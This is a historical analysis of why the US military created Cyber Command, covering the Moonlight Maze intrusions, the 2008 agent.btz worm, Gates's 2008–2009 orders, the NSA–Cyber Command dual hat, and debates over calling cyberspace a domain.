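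The agency has also gone almost two years without a Senate-confirmed director, Matishak (2026) reported in *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* after the latest nominee's hearing on 19 November. The same day, two senators, one from each party, said they planned to hold up the nomination, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*.

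James Lewis, a longtime adviser on cyber policy, told McKay that CISA no longer functioned. That seems too strong, because in September the agency was finalizing a regulation on reporting cyber incidents (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). It also had about 250 new employees waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). But these hires would replace only about a quarter of the people who left.

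Congress created the White House post of national cyber director in 2021, and Trump intends to give it to Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Matishak (2026), in *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar*, reported that the Director of National Intelligence will do the job until the Senate confirms Davies. Beckstrom would presumably have disliked both choices. But Davies spent most of her career in corporate security, so her selection is weak evidence of a military takeover.

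The gap is widest for small utilities. Lewis described local water companies with a dozen employees, one of whom looks after cybersecurity in his spare time. In late August CISA stopped offering infrastructure operators six kinds of free security assessment that it called redundant, and Cyber Command's mission does not include providing them.

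## Why the 2008 breach led to a command and those of 1998 did not

In 1998 the Defense Department discovered that intruders, possibly working for Russia, had been stealing its research. By the end of that year it had a task force of about two dozen people to defend its networks. In October 2008 it discovered a worm on its classified networks that, as far as investigators could tell, had stolen nothing. Eight months later, Gates ordered the creation of a command led by a four-star officer. The amount stolen doesn't explain why the second discovery changed the military much more than the first.

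### Moonlight Maze

The intrusions that investigators named Moonlight Maze began well before anyone connected them. The earliest incident report in the National Security Archive's *Fierce Domain Selected Documents* (2019), a collection of released files, is the Navy's, dated 10 October 1996. Westword, a Denver newspaper, identifies the first known victim as a computer called "baby_doe" at the Colorado School of Mines. The Naval Observatory reported an intrusion in May 1997, less than four weeks before Eligible Receiver began.

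Accounts differ on who first noticed that the intrusions were part of something larger. Warner credits the department's network administrators in 1998. A Spyscape podcast credits a contractor doing routine maintenance at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio one weekend that summer. The FBI at first treated the Ohio intrusions as a local case, and until September 1998 it called them a hacking attack on the Air Force Institute of Technology, the service's graduate school at Wright-Patterson.

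The intruders were hard to trace because they went through other people's computers. *Moonlight Maze* (1998), a memo of 2 December from FBI agents in Cincinnati, describes connections that seemed to start in Russia, pass through the University of Cincinnati and end at Wright-Patterson. An administrator at the base would have seen only a connection from a nearby university. To trace it further back, investigators needed the university's records, and if those pointed to another relay, they needed that relay's records too. The Cincinnati agents had already found connections to other campuses, and they asked ten FBI field offices to contact network administrators from Massachusetts to California. The trail could end at any of these places. In March 1999, the FBI learned that its contact at Auburn University in Alabama could not pick out the connections from Wright-Patterson without knowing the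 base's Internet address.

The files that the Cincinnati agents knew about were sensitive but unclassified, mostly word-processing documents and PowerPoint presentations on cockpit design and computer chips. In July 1999 a London newspaper reported that the intruders might have taken weapons guidance systems and naval intelligence codes. That October, Michael Vatis, who ran the FBI's center for protecting infrastructure, described the stolen material to a Senate subcommittee as unclassified information on "defense technical research matters", according to a report that Information Security News circulated. His account fits the Cincinnati memo better than the newspaper's does.

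Vatis also told the senators that the intrusions "appear to originate in Russia", but that he could say little more. The trade journalist Rachel Chalmers reported that they seemed to come from the Russian Academy of Sciences and took place only during Moscow's business hours. This schedule suggests office workers, which fits a government better than teenagers. But the intruders had used a university in Ohio to hide their origin, and they could have used the academy in the same way.

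Better evidence appeared almost twenty years later. Researchers from King's College London and the security company Kaspersky traced a retired administrator, David Hedges, through a name the FBI had failed to black out. They write on Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, that Hedges still had one of the hijacked relay computers, working, under his desk. Kaspersky's *The Hunt for the Dawn of APTs* links a backdoor the intruders used in 1998 to one used in 2011 by Turla, a hacking group widely believed to be Russian. The researchers told Motherboard they were hesitant to call this proof that the two groups were the same. Russia was probably responsible, but officials in 1999 had much weaker grounds for believing it.

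The US government responded mainly with a criminal investigation. On 2 April 1999 a team from the FBI, the Defense Department and NASA flew to Moscow to ask for help from the Russian government, which may itself have been behind the thefts. The team's primary objective, according to the FBI's *UNSUB(S); Army Research Lab* (1999), was to identify the intruders so that prosecutors could charge them. The United States never publicly charged anyone, and FBI agents were still checking the evidence in January 2008.

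Moonlight Maze also came too late to explain the creation of JTF-CND. The Joint Chiefs decided to create the task force on 23 July 1998, about two months before the FBI renamed the Ohio case. A 2010 official history compiled by JTF-GNO, the task force's successor, credits the decision to Eligible Receiver and Solar Sunrise. The thefts gave the new task force plenty of work but did not lead anyone to expand its authority over the services.

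### Agent.btz reaches the classified networks

Agent.btz is a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It had been on the Internet for months when it turned up on the military computers of a NATO government in June 2008. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011), a Washington Post report based on interviews with two dozen officials and others, gives the fullest public account of what happened next.

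The worm traveled on flash drives. When someone plugged an infected drive into a Windows computer, the autorun feature could start the worm, which copied itself onto the computer and then onto other drives plugged into it. The worm could therefore cross an "air gap", the physical separation between a classified network and the Internet. It reached SIPRNet, which carries secret information, and JWICS, which carries top secret information.

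Nobody knows exactly how the worm got in. Lynn wrote that someone inserted an infected flash drive into a military laptop "at a base in the Middle East", and that the worm then spread to a network run by Central Command. *A decade after Russia hacked the Pentagon, Trump unshackles Cyber Command* (Matishak, 2018) places the laptop in Afghanistan. Nakashima reports that Afghanistan had the most infections, and that the most likely explanation was that someone used a drive in an Internet café and then in a classified machine. But investigators collected thousands of drives and never found the first infected one, so both of the more specific accounts are probably more precise than the evidence allows.

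Once inside, the worm needed instructions on which files to take and how to send them out, so it tried to signal a computer on the Internet. The signals were spotted by a young NSA analyst on a team that the agency had assembled in 2006 to hunt for suspicious activity on secure networks. After a few days' work, the team concluded that the breach was serious. On the afternoon of Friday, 24 October, President Bush was at the agency for a briefing when an aide handed a note about the breach to Richard Schaeffer, the NSA's head of computer protection. Schaeffer told Alexander at 4:30, and that evening NSA officials briefed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the Deputy Secretary of Defense and congressional leaders.

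The team worked through the night on a way to exploit the worm's requests for instructions, which a defender could answer with a command to shut down. On Saturday the analysts put a server in a truck and drove it to a DISA office. They tested the idea at 2:30 in the afternoon, and the worm on the server went dormant.

The NSA had found a remedy within a day, but *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reports that the operation to apply it, called Buckshot Yankee, lasted nearly 14 months. Technicians had to isolate infected computers, take them offline and reformat their drives. General Chilton, the head of Strategic Command, asked how many computers the military had and how they were configured, and more than a month later he still had no answer.

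In November 2008 the department banned removable drives worldwide, and it did not begin allowing some of them again until February 2010. Officers in Iraq and Afghanistan objected, because many used the drives to download combat imagery and share reports. The ban probably did more than any briefing to make officers notice network security. Few commanders would have known or cared that someone had copied a file on cockpit design from a base in Ohio, but everyone who used a flash drive noticed the ban. In May 2009 Chilton said that a year earlier commanders had left cyberspace to "the sys-admin guy".

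### A spy operation or a common worm?

Lynn disclosed the breach in 2010. He called it the most significant in the history of US military computers and described the response as a turning point in American strategy. He also attributed the breach to a foreign intelligence agency, which some of the people who had cleaned up the worm found hard to believe. Shachtman identified agent.btz as a variant of SillyFDC, a three-year-old worm that the security company Symantec had rated a "very low" risk in 2007. "The code was used by Russian hackers before. But who knows?" one officer told him, adding that the investigators had still been working on the question months later.

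The insiders were right that the worm was unimpressive. It also had almost no way to send out any secret files it collected, because the networks it reached, SIPRNet and JWICS, have very few connections to the Internet. Nakashima's sources had seen no evidence that it ever contacted its master computer.

But simplicity is weak evidence against espionage, because an intelligence service has no reason to use a sophisticated tool where a simple one will do. Turla was reportedly still using a modified version of a 1990s tool two decades later. Agent.btz's wide circulation on the Internet is a better reason for doubt, since a criminal's worm would spread that way. Nakashima found former officials divided. Some had no doubt that it was aimed at the Defense Department. Others thought Russians were involved in writing it, but that it could have been the work of organized crime, or that someone else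 had adapted it. Russia called the accusation "groundless".

When Shachtman put the objection to him, Lynn repeated that the worm was "tied to a foreign intelligence service" and declined to give evidence. He agreed that it was not a very capable threat, but argued that this "kind of makes the point", because if such a limited worm could compromise the networks, the department clearly needed a new strategy. This argument for reorganizing the military is persuasive whoever wrote the worm, since a headquarters that can't count its computers will have trouble with any intruder. The attribution to a foreign spy agency remains unproven in public, and it mainly made the story more alarming.

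### The two halves of 2004

The Defense Department had no joint organization for network defense to build on in 1998, but by 2008 it had one for defense and another for attack, both under Strategic Command.

They had once been a single unit. When JTF-CND took on attack as well as defense, it became Joint Task Force-Computer Network Operations, which had more than 100 people by October 2002. In August 2003 Admiral James Ellis, then head of Strategic Command, moved the attack mission to a new staff at Fort Meade in Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. The next year Rumsfeld and Strategic Command turned the two parts into larger organizations:

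- Joint Task Force-Global Network Operations (JTF-GNO) defended and operated the department's networks from Arlington, Virginia. It absorbed parts of DISA's monitoring centers, and DISA's director commanded it.
- Joint Functional Component Command-Network Warfare (JFCC-NW) planned network attacks from Fort Meade. The NSA's director commanded it.

Warner explains that the aim was to let both halves grow while keeping them under one combatant commander. Each half had a three-star leader and could draw on an agency with thousands of employees. The arrangement also meant that the people who defended military networks worked for a different leader from those who knew most about breaking into them.

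Buckshot Yankee needed both JTF-GNO and JFCC-NW, along with the NSA. JTF-GNO did most of the work of removing the worm and, by its own count, coordinated the defenders of 64 commands, services and agencies. The NSA's hackers searched foreign networks for new variants so that defenders could prepare for them. JFCC-NW suggested ways to disable the worm on computers outside the military, including some in other countries, but senior officials refused because the intrusion looked like spying rather than an attack. At JTF-GNO's closing ceremony in 2010, Chilton said that command and control had not been "as tight as it needed to be", according to DVIDS, a military news service.

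### Gates's two orders

On 12 November 2008, within three weeks of the Friday briefing, Gates put JTF-GNO under the operational control of JFCC-NW, effective immediately. Sprenger (2008), in *Gates Directs Realignment of Military Cyberwarfare Shops*, quotes Gates's memo on the "pressing need" for a single command structure to handle "the full range of military cyberspace missions". Alexander, who already ran the NSA and JFCC-NW, now also directed the defense of the networks. Kuehl, the scholar who had defended the word "domain", told Sprenger that this was "a normalization of cyberspace as a warfighting domain".

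DISA lost the most from this decision, which came while it was changing directors. The previous director had retired that year, and Lieutenant General Carroll Pollett took over that same month. Pollett came from Strategic Command, where he had been chief of staff. The change may have made resistance less likely, though there is no record of anyone at DISA planning to resist.

The Department of Defense made the arrangement permanent with its order of 23 June 2009, which directed Strategic Command to create Cyber Command as a subordinate headquarters and to abolish both JTF-GNO and JFCC-NW before the new command became fully operational. Gates would recommend that the NSA's director also lead Cyber Command and receive a fourth star. If that post fell vacant, the command's deputy would run Cyber Command and the NSA's deputy would run the agency until another general or admiral took over both.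 DISA's director would continue to run DISA and provide technical help. Each service had to propose a component to support Cyber Command, and Strategic Command had until 1 September to submit a detailed plan.

Gates settled an argument that had troubled JTF-CND since its first meeting by making the services, agencies and other combatant commands responsible for complying with Cyber Command's directions on operating and defending the networks. His order was otherwise cautious. He wrote that it "reinforces but does not expand" Strategic Command's authority, and he asked the department's policy chief to review policy and strategy at the same time. He set aside no money in the order. The word "domain" does not appear in it, which is a further reason to doubt Lynn's later claim that the label led to the command.

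The choice of commander drew criticism at once. In The Washington Times (2009), one critic accepted that intelligence agencies had an important role but argued that they "should not be in command of all things cyber". In 1998 the services had refused to let an agency direct their networks. Now the head of an agency would do so, but as a commander in the military chain of command, which removed their formal objection.

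### The two years compared

The table compares the 1998 intrusions, including Solar Sunrise, with the 2008 breach. The last column is a judgment about how well the evidence supports each factor as a cause of the different outcomes.

| Factor | 1998 | 2008 | Support as a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks breached | Unclassified | Unclassified, secret and top secret | Good |
| Known loss | Research files | None | None: the larger loss had the smaller effect |
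| Culprit | Teenagers; suspected Russians | Suspected Russians, disputed | Weak |
| Who found it | Air Force monitors and network administrators | The NSA | Moderate |
| Who stood to gain | DISA, a little; the services stood to lose control | The NSA and its director | Moderate |
| Organizations ready to merge | None | JTF-GNO and JFCC-NW | Strong |
| The Secretary's involvement | Approved the charter after the Joint Chiefs had chosen the design | Signed both orders himself | Strong on speed |
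| Money | Posts for about two dozen people | Bush's large cybersecurity program, but none in the June order | Weak |
| Rival proposals | San Antonio, DISA or an existing command | The Air Force had just scaled down its own plan | Weak |

The best-supported explanation is that two organizations were ready to merge. Both of Gates's orders consisted largely of rearranging them. In 1998, according to JTF-GNO's history, officials knew the job would eventually need a permanent home under a combatant command, but they couldn't agree quickly on which one, so they created a task force as a temporary solution. Gates didn't have this problem because both organizations already belonged to Strategic Command.

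But the two halves had existed since 2004 without anyone merging them. Intruders also attacked the Defense Department in late 2006 and early 2007, and no merger followed. Something else must have changed in 2008, and the most likely explanation is that the worm reached classified networks. According to the department's press service, Lynn admitted in September 2010 that the department had believed its classified networks were safe from intruders until the worm reached them. Officials could dismiss the theft of unclassified files as a risk that came with using the Internet, but they could not dismiss a breach of a network that held the battle plans for two wars.

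The NSA's part in the discovery probably influenced who took charge. Its analysts had found the worm and devised the remedy, while its hackers tracked new versions abroad, so the agency could point to a recent example of intelligence helping defense. Alexander told Nakashima that the breach was "a great catalyst" for the new command. He gained more from it than anyone, so his word alone is weak evidence, but Gates's decision to put the defensive half under the offensive one fits his account. In 1998 Air Force monitors and FBI agents did much of the work, and neither organization was in a position to run the whole department's networks.

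Gates's personal involvement explains the speed of the decision better than the reason for it. In 1998 each service could object as the question moved up to the Joint Chiefs. A Secretary can skip most of that process by signing an order. But Gates had been Secretary for almost two years before the breach, so his authority doesn't explain why he used it in November 2008.

Officials were unsure of the culprit in both Moonlight Maze and Buckshot Yankee, so knowing who was responsible can't explain why only the second led to a command. There is no good evidence that the Air Force's retreat or the money in Bush's program influenced Gates's decision.

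### Was the merger coming anyway?

In a rival account, the Pentagon was already moving toward a single organization and the worm only sped up the move. Shachtman reports that senior officers were considering a consolidation before November 2008 and that Buckshot Yankee "turbo-charged" the process. Warner, Cyber Command's historian, writes that "modest operational successes" by both halves helped convince Gates in 2008 to link them. He does not mention the worm in explaining the decision, and the command's *Our History* omits the breach.

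A planned move also supports this account. Under a round of base closures decided in 2005, DISA and JTF-GNO were due to start moving to Fort Meade in October 2010. The military's network defenders would then have worked on the same Army post as its network attackers, and someone would surely have asked why the two groups had separate commanders.

There is also good evidence that the breach led to the command. Gates gave the first order 19 days after the NSA briefed the Pentagon's leaders, and he called the need "pressing". U.S. Cyber Command (2020) recounts in a tenth-anniversary article that he saw the intrusion as a warning and then directed the creation of the command. Matishak reports that Gates already intended a four-star command when he made the November change. The June order does not mention the worm, but that is weak evidence against a link, because the order went to the whole department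 and the incident was still classified.

Both accounts are probably right. Gates could decide in 19 days because planning was already under way, and the worm prompted him to decide when he did. Without the worm, the merger might have come with the move to Fort Meade, perhaps a year or two later than it did. That timing is only a guess, and objections from DISA or the services could have delayed the merger much longer. A merger in calmer circumstances might also have given less to the NSA.

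Warner's explanation and the insiders' are harder to reconcile. Warner describes successes, while Chilton and the officers who spoke to Shachtman describe a military that struggled with a minor worm. JTF-GNO's history, which presents the autumn of 2008 as the unit "at its finest", also calls the attack a "wake-up call". Perhaps Gates concluded both that the two organizations did useful work and that they would do it better together. No public document gives his reasoning in detail.

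### How much two years can prove

This comparison covers too few cases to isolate a single cause. Nearly all nine factors in the table changed between 1998 and 2008, along with much else. By 2008 the military depended far more on its networks and was fighting two wars. The same facts could also support the argument that the worm's spread among troops in combat was decisive. The attacks of 2006 and 2007 help a little, because they show that having the command's two halves ready was not enough, but they add only one more case.

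The 2008 response also built on the one from 1998. JTF-GNO descended directly from the task force that the Joint Chiefs had approved in July 1998, less than six months after Air Force monitors noticed Solar Sunrise. That was a substantial response for a department with no joint network defenders. It put a general in the chain of command and gave later secretaries an organization to enlarge, split and finally merge. If the Joint Chiefs had done nothing in 1998, Gates would first have had to decide who was in charge of defending the networks, and he could hardly have done that in 19 days.

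## The officials who pushed for military cyber power

Gates signed the orders that created Cyber Command, but others had argued for years for the changes that made it possible. Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan arranged the exercise that alarmed the Pentagon's leaders in 1997. General Keith Alexander campaigned for a single command and became its first head. Later, a group of much more junior officers pressed the Army to create a branch for cyber operations. The Pentagon might have made much the same changes without any of these officers, because intrusions were multiplying and the military relied more on its networks every year.

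### How militaries change

Barry Posen, a political scientist, argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed forces seldom change much on their own, because large organizations value predictability and independence. Civilians force change on them when a foreign threat grows, often with help from dissenting officers who have the technical knowledge that politicians lack. One of his main examples is 1930s Britain, where ministers insisted on fighters for air defense while the Royal Air Force preferred bombers. If he is right, we would expect the Pentagon to have neglected its networks until a president or a Secretary of Defense intervened.

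Stephen Rosen disagreed in *Winning the Next War* (1991). He thought dissenters made poor allies for civilians because other officers ignore them. In peacetime, he argued, change comes from senior officers who already have their service's respect and who open a path to promotion for younger officers practicing the new kind of warfare. This takes about a generation because the younger officers have to rise through the ranks. Between the world wars, for example, a law reserved command of American aircraft carriers for aviators, which gave young Navy pilots a path to command. If Rosen is right, respected generals should have created career paths in cyber operations before a powerful cyber command emerged.

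*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon's study of health and transportation policy, describes policy entrepreneurs. These people invest time and reputation in a particular solution and often have it ready long before anyone wants it. When a crisis or a new administration draws attention to a suitable problem, they have to attach their solution to it quickly, because attention soon moves on. If Kingdon is right, someone with access to the Secretary should have had a plan for a command before the breach that supposedly inspired it.

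### Minihan's campaign

Minihan learned about the problem while commanding the Air Force's information warfare center in San Antonio. Its technicians kept detecting break-ins to military networks, but few senior officers "took notice or cared," Kaplan writes. Minihan became the Air Force's intelligence chief in late 1994 and then director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which studies foreign militaries for the Pentagon. In both jobs he struggled to get others to take computer security seriously.

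He had some success in those years. While he was the Air Force's intelligence chief, he campaigned for the combat unit that became the 609th Squadron. But the Air Force already liked the idea, and he had no comparable success with the rest of the department. His time at the Defense Intelligence Agency is also a poor test of how persuasive he was, because it lasted only from September 1995 to February 1996, according to a DIA obituary (2025).

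As director of the NSA, Minihan could stage a demonstration. The agency already had a red team that tried to break into new equipment before the government bought it. A directive President George H. W. Bush signed in 1990 also allowed the NSA to test military systems by attacking them if the Secretary of Defense consented in writing, and Secretary William Perry did.

Minihan had heard that hackers always won the small exercises held against Army battalions and Air Force wings, but those results had not influenced the Pentagon's leaders. The Eligible Receiver exercise belonged to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, so its results went to the department's top leaders.

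The exercise made John Hamre take information warfare more seriously. A few weeks earlier, Minihan had briefed Hamre, who was about to become Deputy Secretary of Defense, on the subject and the need for a bigger budget. "Ken, you're giving me a headache," Hamre replied. He distrusted the NSA and had tried to cut its funding. After the exercise, the red team's leader showed him photographs of password lists found in the trash and brought recordings of officers reading their passwords to strangers. Hamre then wanted to know who was going to fix the problem. Minihan had also said there was "no need to piss off a four-star" and removed a line from the briefing about cracking the chairman's own password.

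These stories flatter Minihan, and some must have come from him or people close to him. The NSA is not neutral either. Its Hall of Honor tribute, *Lt. Gen. Kenneth A. Minihan, USAF*, credits his direction of the exercise with having "shocked DoD into preparing" for cyberspace as a domain. Still, the exercise did prompt the Pentagon to start work months before Solar Sunrise, though the result was only a very small task force.

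### Alexander and the dual hat

Alexander became director of the NSA in 2005, after encouraging the growth of the Army's small hacking unit in two earlier posts. Warner records that Alexander advocated creating Cyber Command. Much of what he said inside the Pentagon concerned classified programs, so his reasoning is easier to follow in his later testimony to Congress.

Alexander's case for tying the command to the NSA was mainly practical. In 2013 he told Congress that attacking a network requires "a deep, persistent and pervasive presence" on it beforehand. The NSA already had that presence in many foreign networks because it was spying on them. A command with no link to the agency would have had to break in again and might have exposed the NSA's operators. A single leader could also decide when an attack was worth losing a source. And there were too few experts to staff two separate organizations.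 As late as 2012, Alexander told Congress that both the command and the country were "critically short" of skilled people.

The NSA's director had already been in charge of the military's network attack headquarters since 2004, the year before Alexander took over the agency. Alexander added network defense to the role and had it raised to four-star rank.

Gates was receptive before the worm appeared. In his memoir, *Duty* (2014), he recalls asking Pentagon lawyers soon after he took office what kind of cyberattack would count as an act of war. Three years later, he was still waiting for a good answer. Memoirs usually favor their authors, and this story puts Gates ahead of his own department. But it suggests that Alexander didn't have to convince Gates that the subject mattered, only that Alexander had the right organization for it.

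Critics of the dual hat think that the two jobs are too big for one person and that the missions conflict. James Clapper, a former Director of National Intelligence, told senators it was not "healthy" to subordinate the NSA to a military command, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA before Alexander, also wanted the two separated. Under the dual hat, the same person is responsible for protecting intelligence sources and for carrying out attacks that may destroy them. This avoids disputes between two agencies, but it also means that nobody outside hears the arguments for both protecting a source and attacking.

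The campaign against the Islamic State in 2016 showed the limits of having one person lead both the NSA and Cyber Command. Ashton Carter, Secretary of Defense at the time, later complained that when Cyber Command produced something useful, the intelligence community tended to delay it or try to prevent its use. Cyber Command's own review of one operation described long negotiations with other agencies over targets outside Iraq and Syria. Alexander's successor, Admiral Michael Rogers, could settle disputes between the NSA and Cyber Command, but the dual hat gave him no authority over other agencies.

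Carter and Clapper recommended a split that year. Rogers thought Cyber Command was not ready, and Senator John McCain publicly objected to rushing the decision in an administration's last months. President Obama then said he supported "ending the dual-hat arrangement" but left office before it happened. When Cyber Command became a full combatant command in 2018, Secretary of Defense James Mattis did not decide whether to end the arrangement.

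The arrangement was supposed to be temporary, as MeriTalk notes, but it is still in place in late 2026. Trump and his allies had been expected to end it, but in 2025 they decided to leave it alone for the time being. The Record reported an estimate that dissolving it would take up to three years and fully reassembling the two organizations another three.

The risk of relying on one person became obvious in April 2025, when the administration fired General Timothy Haugh as head of both the NSA and Cyber Command without a public explanation. Opening remarks at a U.S. Senate hearing cited the orderly handover to an acting leader as evidence of the "absolute importance" of the dual hat. The dismissal could equally be evidence against the arrangement, since it left both organizations without a permanent head for almost a year. General Joshua Rudd, whose cyber background DefenseScoop (2026) described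 as limited, took over in March 2026. The following month, he told senators that holding both jobs let him make decisions "at the speed of war". In September he began reorganizing the NSA into five "mission centers". It was unclear how this would affect the agency's relationship with Cyber Command (Matishak, 2026).

### The officers who wanted an Army cyber branch

In 2014, four years after Alexander asked the Army for its cyber forces, the Army created a cyber branch that new lieutenants could join directly, like the infantry or the artillery. It could have left the work to its signal and intelligence branches, or created a specialty for officers to join later in their careers, as it did for space. The Army moved unusually fast, given that it did not give aviation its own branch until almost four decades after the Air Force became independent in 1947.

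*Cultural Change in Military Organizations*, by Erica Lonergan and Jack Snyder of Columbia University, attributes the branch to a loose group of officers they call "culture entrepreneurs". Most came from the fringes of other specialties, and many held teaching or research posts at West Point. Lonergan and Snyder interviewed some of these officers, mostly in 2022, read their writings from the period, and compared what they had asked for with what the Army did. They present the case as a way to develop a theory, not to test one.

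The officers succeeded where they could make cyber operations look like traditional soldiering. They wrote about "maneuver" in cyberspace and compared their operators to infantry. They wanted the new branch to be called "Cyber" instead of "Cyber Corps", because support branches such as the Signal Corps use "Corps" and the infantry does not. Its insignia has crossed lightning bolts, to resemble the infantry's crossed rifles and the artillery's crossed cannons. "No one asked us for the insignia; we just did it," one of its designers recalled. The Army classed the branch with its combat arms and gave it the number 17, between aviation and special forces.

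These officials were much less successful at changing how the Army manages its people. They had wanted to recruit self-taught hackers, fill technical jobs by skill instead of rank, and let good programmers keep programming for their whole careers. But the Army kept its centralized promotion boards and its preference for generalist leaders. One commander put the leaders of a cyber unit through a physically and mentally exhausting test modeled on the Army's Ranger training. Officers who had helped build the unit had to requalify for it, and they called the test the "hunger games".

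Some of the resistance reflected practical concerns rather than prejudice. One person Lonergan and Snyder interviewed conceded that specialists who never learned how the rest of the Army works would lose the ability to integrate with it. If a brilliant programmer can't explain a tool to an infantry commander, the commander may never use it. But the Army now has trouble filling senior cyber posts with people who understand the technology. Gregory Conti, one of the branch's early advocates, told the researchers that "culturally, cyber is always an afterthought."

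Lonergan and Snyder suggest that a separate cyber service may be the only way to resolve the conflict, but warn that it could reproduce the same problems. A proposal to create one under the Army narrowly failed in the Senate in June 2026 (Novelly, 2026, *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate*).

The study is more convincing about the branch's character than about the decision to create it. The officers were writing about a cyber branch as early as 2009, so they did not invent their role in hindsight. But their articles show that they wanted a branch, not that they persuaded anyone. Lonergan and Snyder themselves write that military leaders largely drove the decision, especially Alexander and General Raymond Odierno, the Army's chief of staff. The junior officers seem to have had most influence after the decision, because the order creating the branch gave little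 detail about what it should be like.

### Would it have happened anyway?

The table matches four of the changes with the theory that fits each one best.

| Change | Who pushed for it | What helped them | Closest theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTF-CND, 1998 | Minihan | Eligible Receiver, then Solar Sunrise | Kingdon |
| Cyber Command, ordered in 2009 | Alexander and Gates | The worm on classified networks | Kingdon, with some of Posen |
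| Army cyber branch, 2014 | Odierno, Alexander and junior officers | Cyber Command's demand for people | Rosen |
| Navy cyber career field, 2023 | Congress | Concern about readiness | Posen |

Rosen's theory gets the order wrong for the case as a whole, because the new careers mostly came after the command. Posen is right that civilians can force a decision, but Wynne's cyber command for the Air Force did not last after he left. Kingdon's theory fits best, partly because it is so flexible that, after any successful reform, it is easy to find someone who wanted it and an event that helped. A harder test is to look for times when both were present but no reform followed. This happened with the intrusions of late 2006 and early 2007, when Alexander was already running the NSA but no merger followed.

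Growing dependence on networks would arguably have forced the change without any of these people. Solar Sunrise came only eight months after Eligible Receiver and would have frightened the Pentagon even if Minihan had never become NSA director. The Netherlands, Germany and France all created military cyber commands in the 2010s, but they had the American example to copy, so their decisions are weak evidence of what the United States would have done without these officials.

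Before 1997, intrusions alone had prompted very little change. Neither DISA's tests nor the break-in at Rome Laboratory led to a joint organization for network defense. The threat also can't explain the form of the response, because the Army, Navy and Air Force faced much the same intruders but each chose a different career system.

The surviving evidence probably exaggerates what individuals achieved. Advocates who won are happy to give interviews, but officers who quietly blocked a proposal rarely write about it. People who campaigned for other solutions and lost are mostly missing from the record, which makes determined advocacy look more effective than it is.

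Even so, Minihan and Alexander mattered. Without Minihan, the Pentagon would probably still have created a joint task force after a serious intrusion, perhaps a year or two later. Without Alexander, it would probably still have merged network attack and defense at some point. These are guesses, but Alexander's influence is easier to see in the command's form than in its existence. With a Secretary of Defense from a different background, or a less ambitious NSA director, the Pentagon might well have chosen someone other than the head of the NSA to lead the command.

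## What domain status changed

By 2018 the United States had a full combatant command for cyberspace, 133 teams to fight there, and new rules that made it easier to attack foreign networks. Orders, laws and budgets created the command and its forces. The Pentagon had been calling cyberspace a domain for about ten years by then, but the label mostly made some arguments easier to win.

### What the words did

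Jordan Branch's *What's in a Name?* makes the fullest case that the words themselves mattered. Branch calls "cyberspace domain" a "foundational metaphor", meaning a comparison built into a label. Listeners can recognize an official's warning of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" as a comparison and object to it, but few notice that talk of operating "in cyberspace" compares computer networks to a physical place.

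The words "cyberspace" and "domain" also narrow each other's meaning. William Gibson, the novelist who coined "cyberspace" in the early 1980s, later called it "evocative and essentially meaningless". "Domain" can refer to a set in mathematics or a medieval lord's land. Used together in a military document, the two words put computer networks on a list with land, sea, air and space, and officers could then borrow ideas such as superiority and high ground from the other four. The term "information warfare" had never worked as well, because commanders have always needed information and it was unclear what was new.

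Branch argues that this language not only gave the military an advantage over civilian agencies but also helped supporters of a joint command against the Air Force. Operating in a complicated technical system arguably has more in common with flying than with fighting on land, which suited the Air Force. But if cyberspace is a domain equal to the air, a service already devoted to the air has no special claim to it, and a separate joint organization seems natural.

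The history of the Air Force's bid doesn't fit this argument well. Air Force leaders were among the first in the Pentagon to call cyberspace a domain, and they used the word to justify a command of their own. Their bid failed mainly because of mishandled nuclear weapons and opposition from their own generals. The analogy with the other domains also supports creating a new service rather than a new command, since no combatant command is responsible for land, sea or air. And the military creates commands for things that nobody calls domains, such as transportation. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would create a command for autonomous systems, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026).

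Another difficulty is that Gates's order of June 2009 does not contain the word "domain". Branch argues that military writers had come to use "cyberspace" alone to mean the whole phrase, and the order does refer to threats "in cyberspace". That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because almost any official document about networks from those years would count as evidence for it.

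Branch has better evidence about Cyber Command's later strategy. In 2018 the command adopted "persistent engagement", which meant constantly confronting foreign hackers on networks outside the United States instead of waiting for them to attack. General Paul Nakasone, who then led the command, defended the policy in 2019 by saying that "our naval forces do not defend by staying in port". But a warship can patrol the high seas, which belong to nobody, while an American hacker who "defends forward" is often inside a computer that belongs to someone in another country. The naval comparison seemed natural because cyberspace was thought of as a domain, and it made a controversial policy sound routine.

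### Other words, other outcomes?

Branch also considers what might have happened with different words. Without "domain", DHS might have argued more successfully that networks were mainly a civilian matter. If Gibson had not coined "cyberspace", officials might have found another spatial word, though few are as convenient. If they had simply talked about "the Internet", they might have thought more about connections between machines and less about territory.

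The most useful of these thought experiments swaps the vocabularies of the Pentagon and DHS. The Pentagon already had a definition of protecting "critical infrastructure", the term DHS prefers, that covers measures such as hardening a system or adding a backup. Officials working from that definition would have struggled to present an attack on a Russian organization's Internet access as an obvious response to election interference. If DHS had thought in spatial terms, it might have treated networks like borders and concentrated on stopping intruders at the edge.

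But DHS did something very similar with its EINSTEIN sensors without using the spatial vocabulary. This suggests that the department's choices depended at least as much on its technology and legal powers as on its words.

We can't test how the 2000s would have gone if the military had used different language, and Branch says that language made some outcomes more likely without determining them. The label probably strengthened the military's position against civilian agencies and helped Cyber Command justify its later strategy. It probably made little difference to whether the command was created, since Gates had two organizations ready to merge and a worm on his classified networks.

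### The command and its teams

By the end of 2010 the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each had a headquarters to support Cyber Command. Warner records that Strategic Command gave Cyber Command operational control of various service cyber units late that year. This was a real change, because Campbell had asked for the same power over the services' network defenders in 1998 and not received it.

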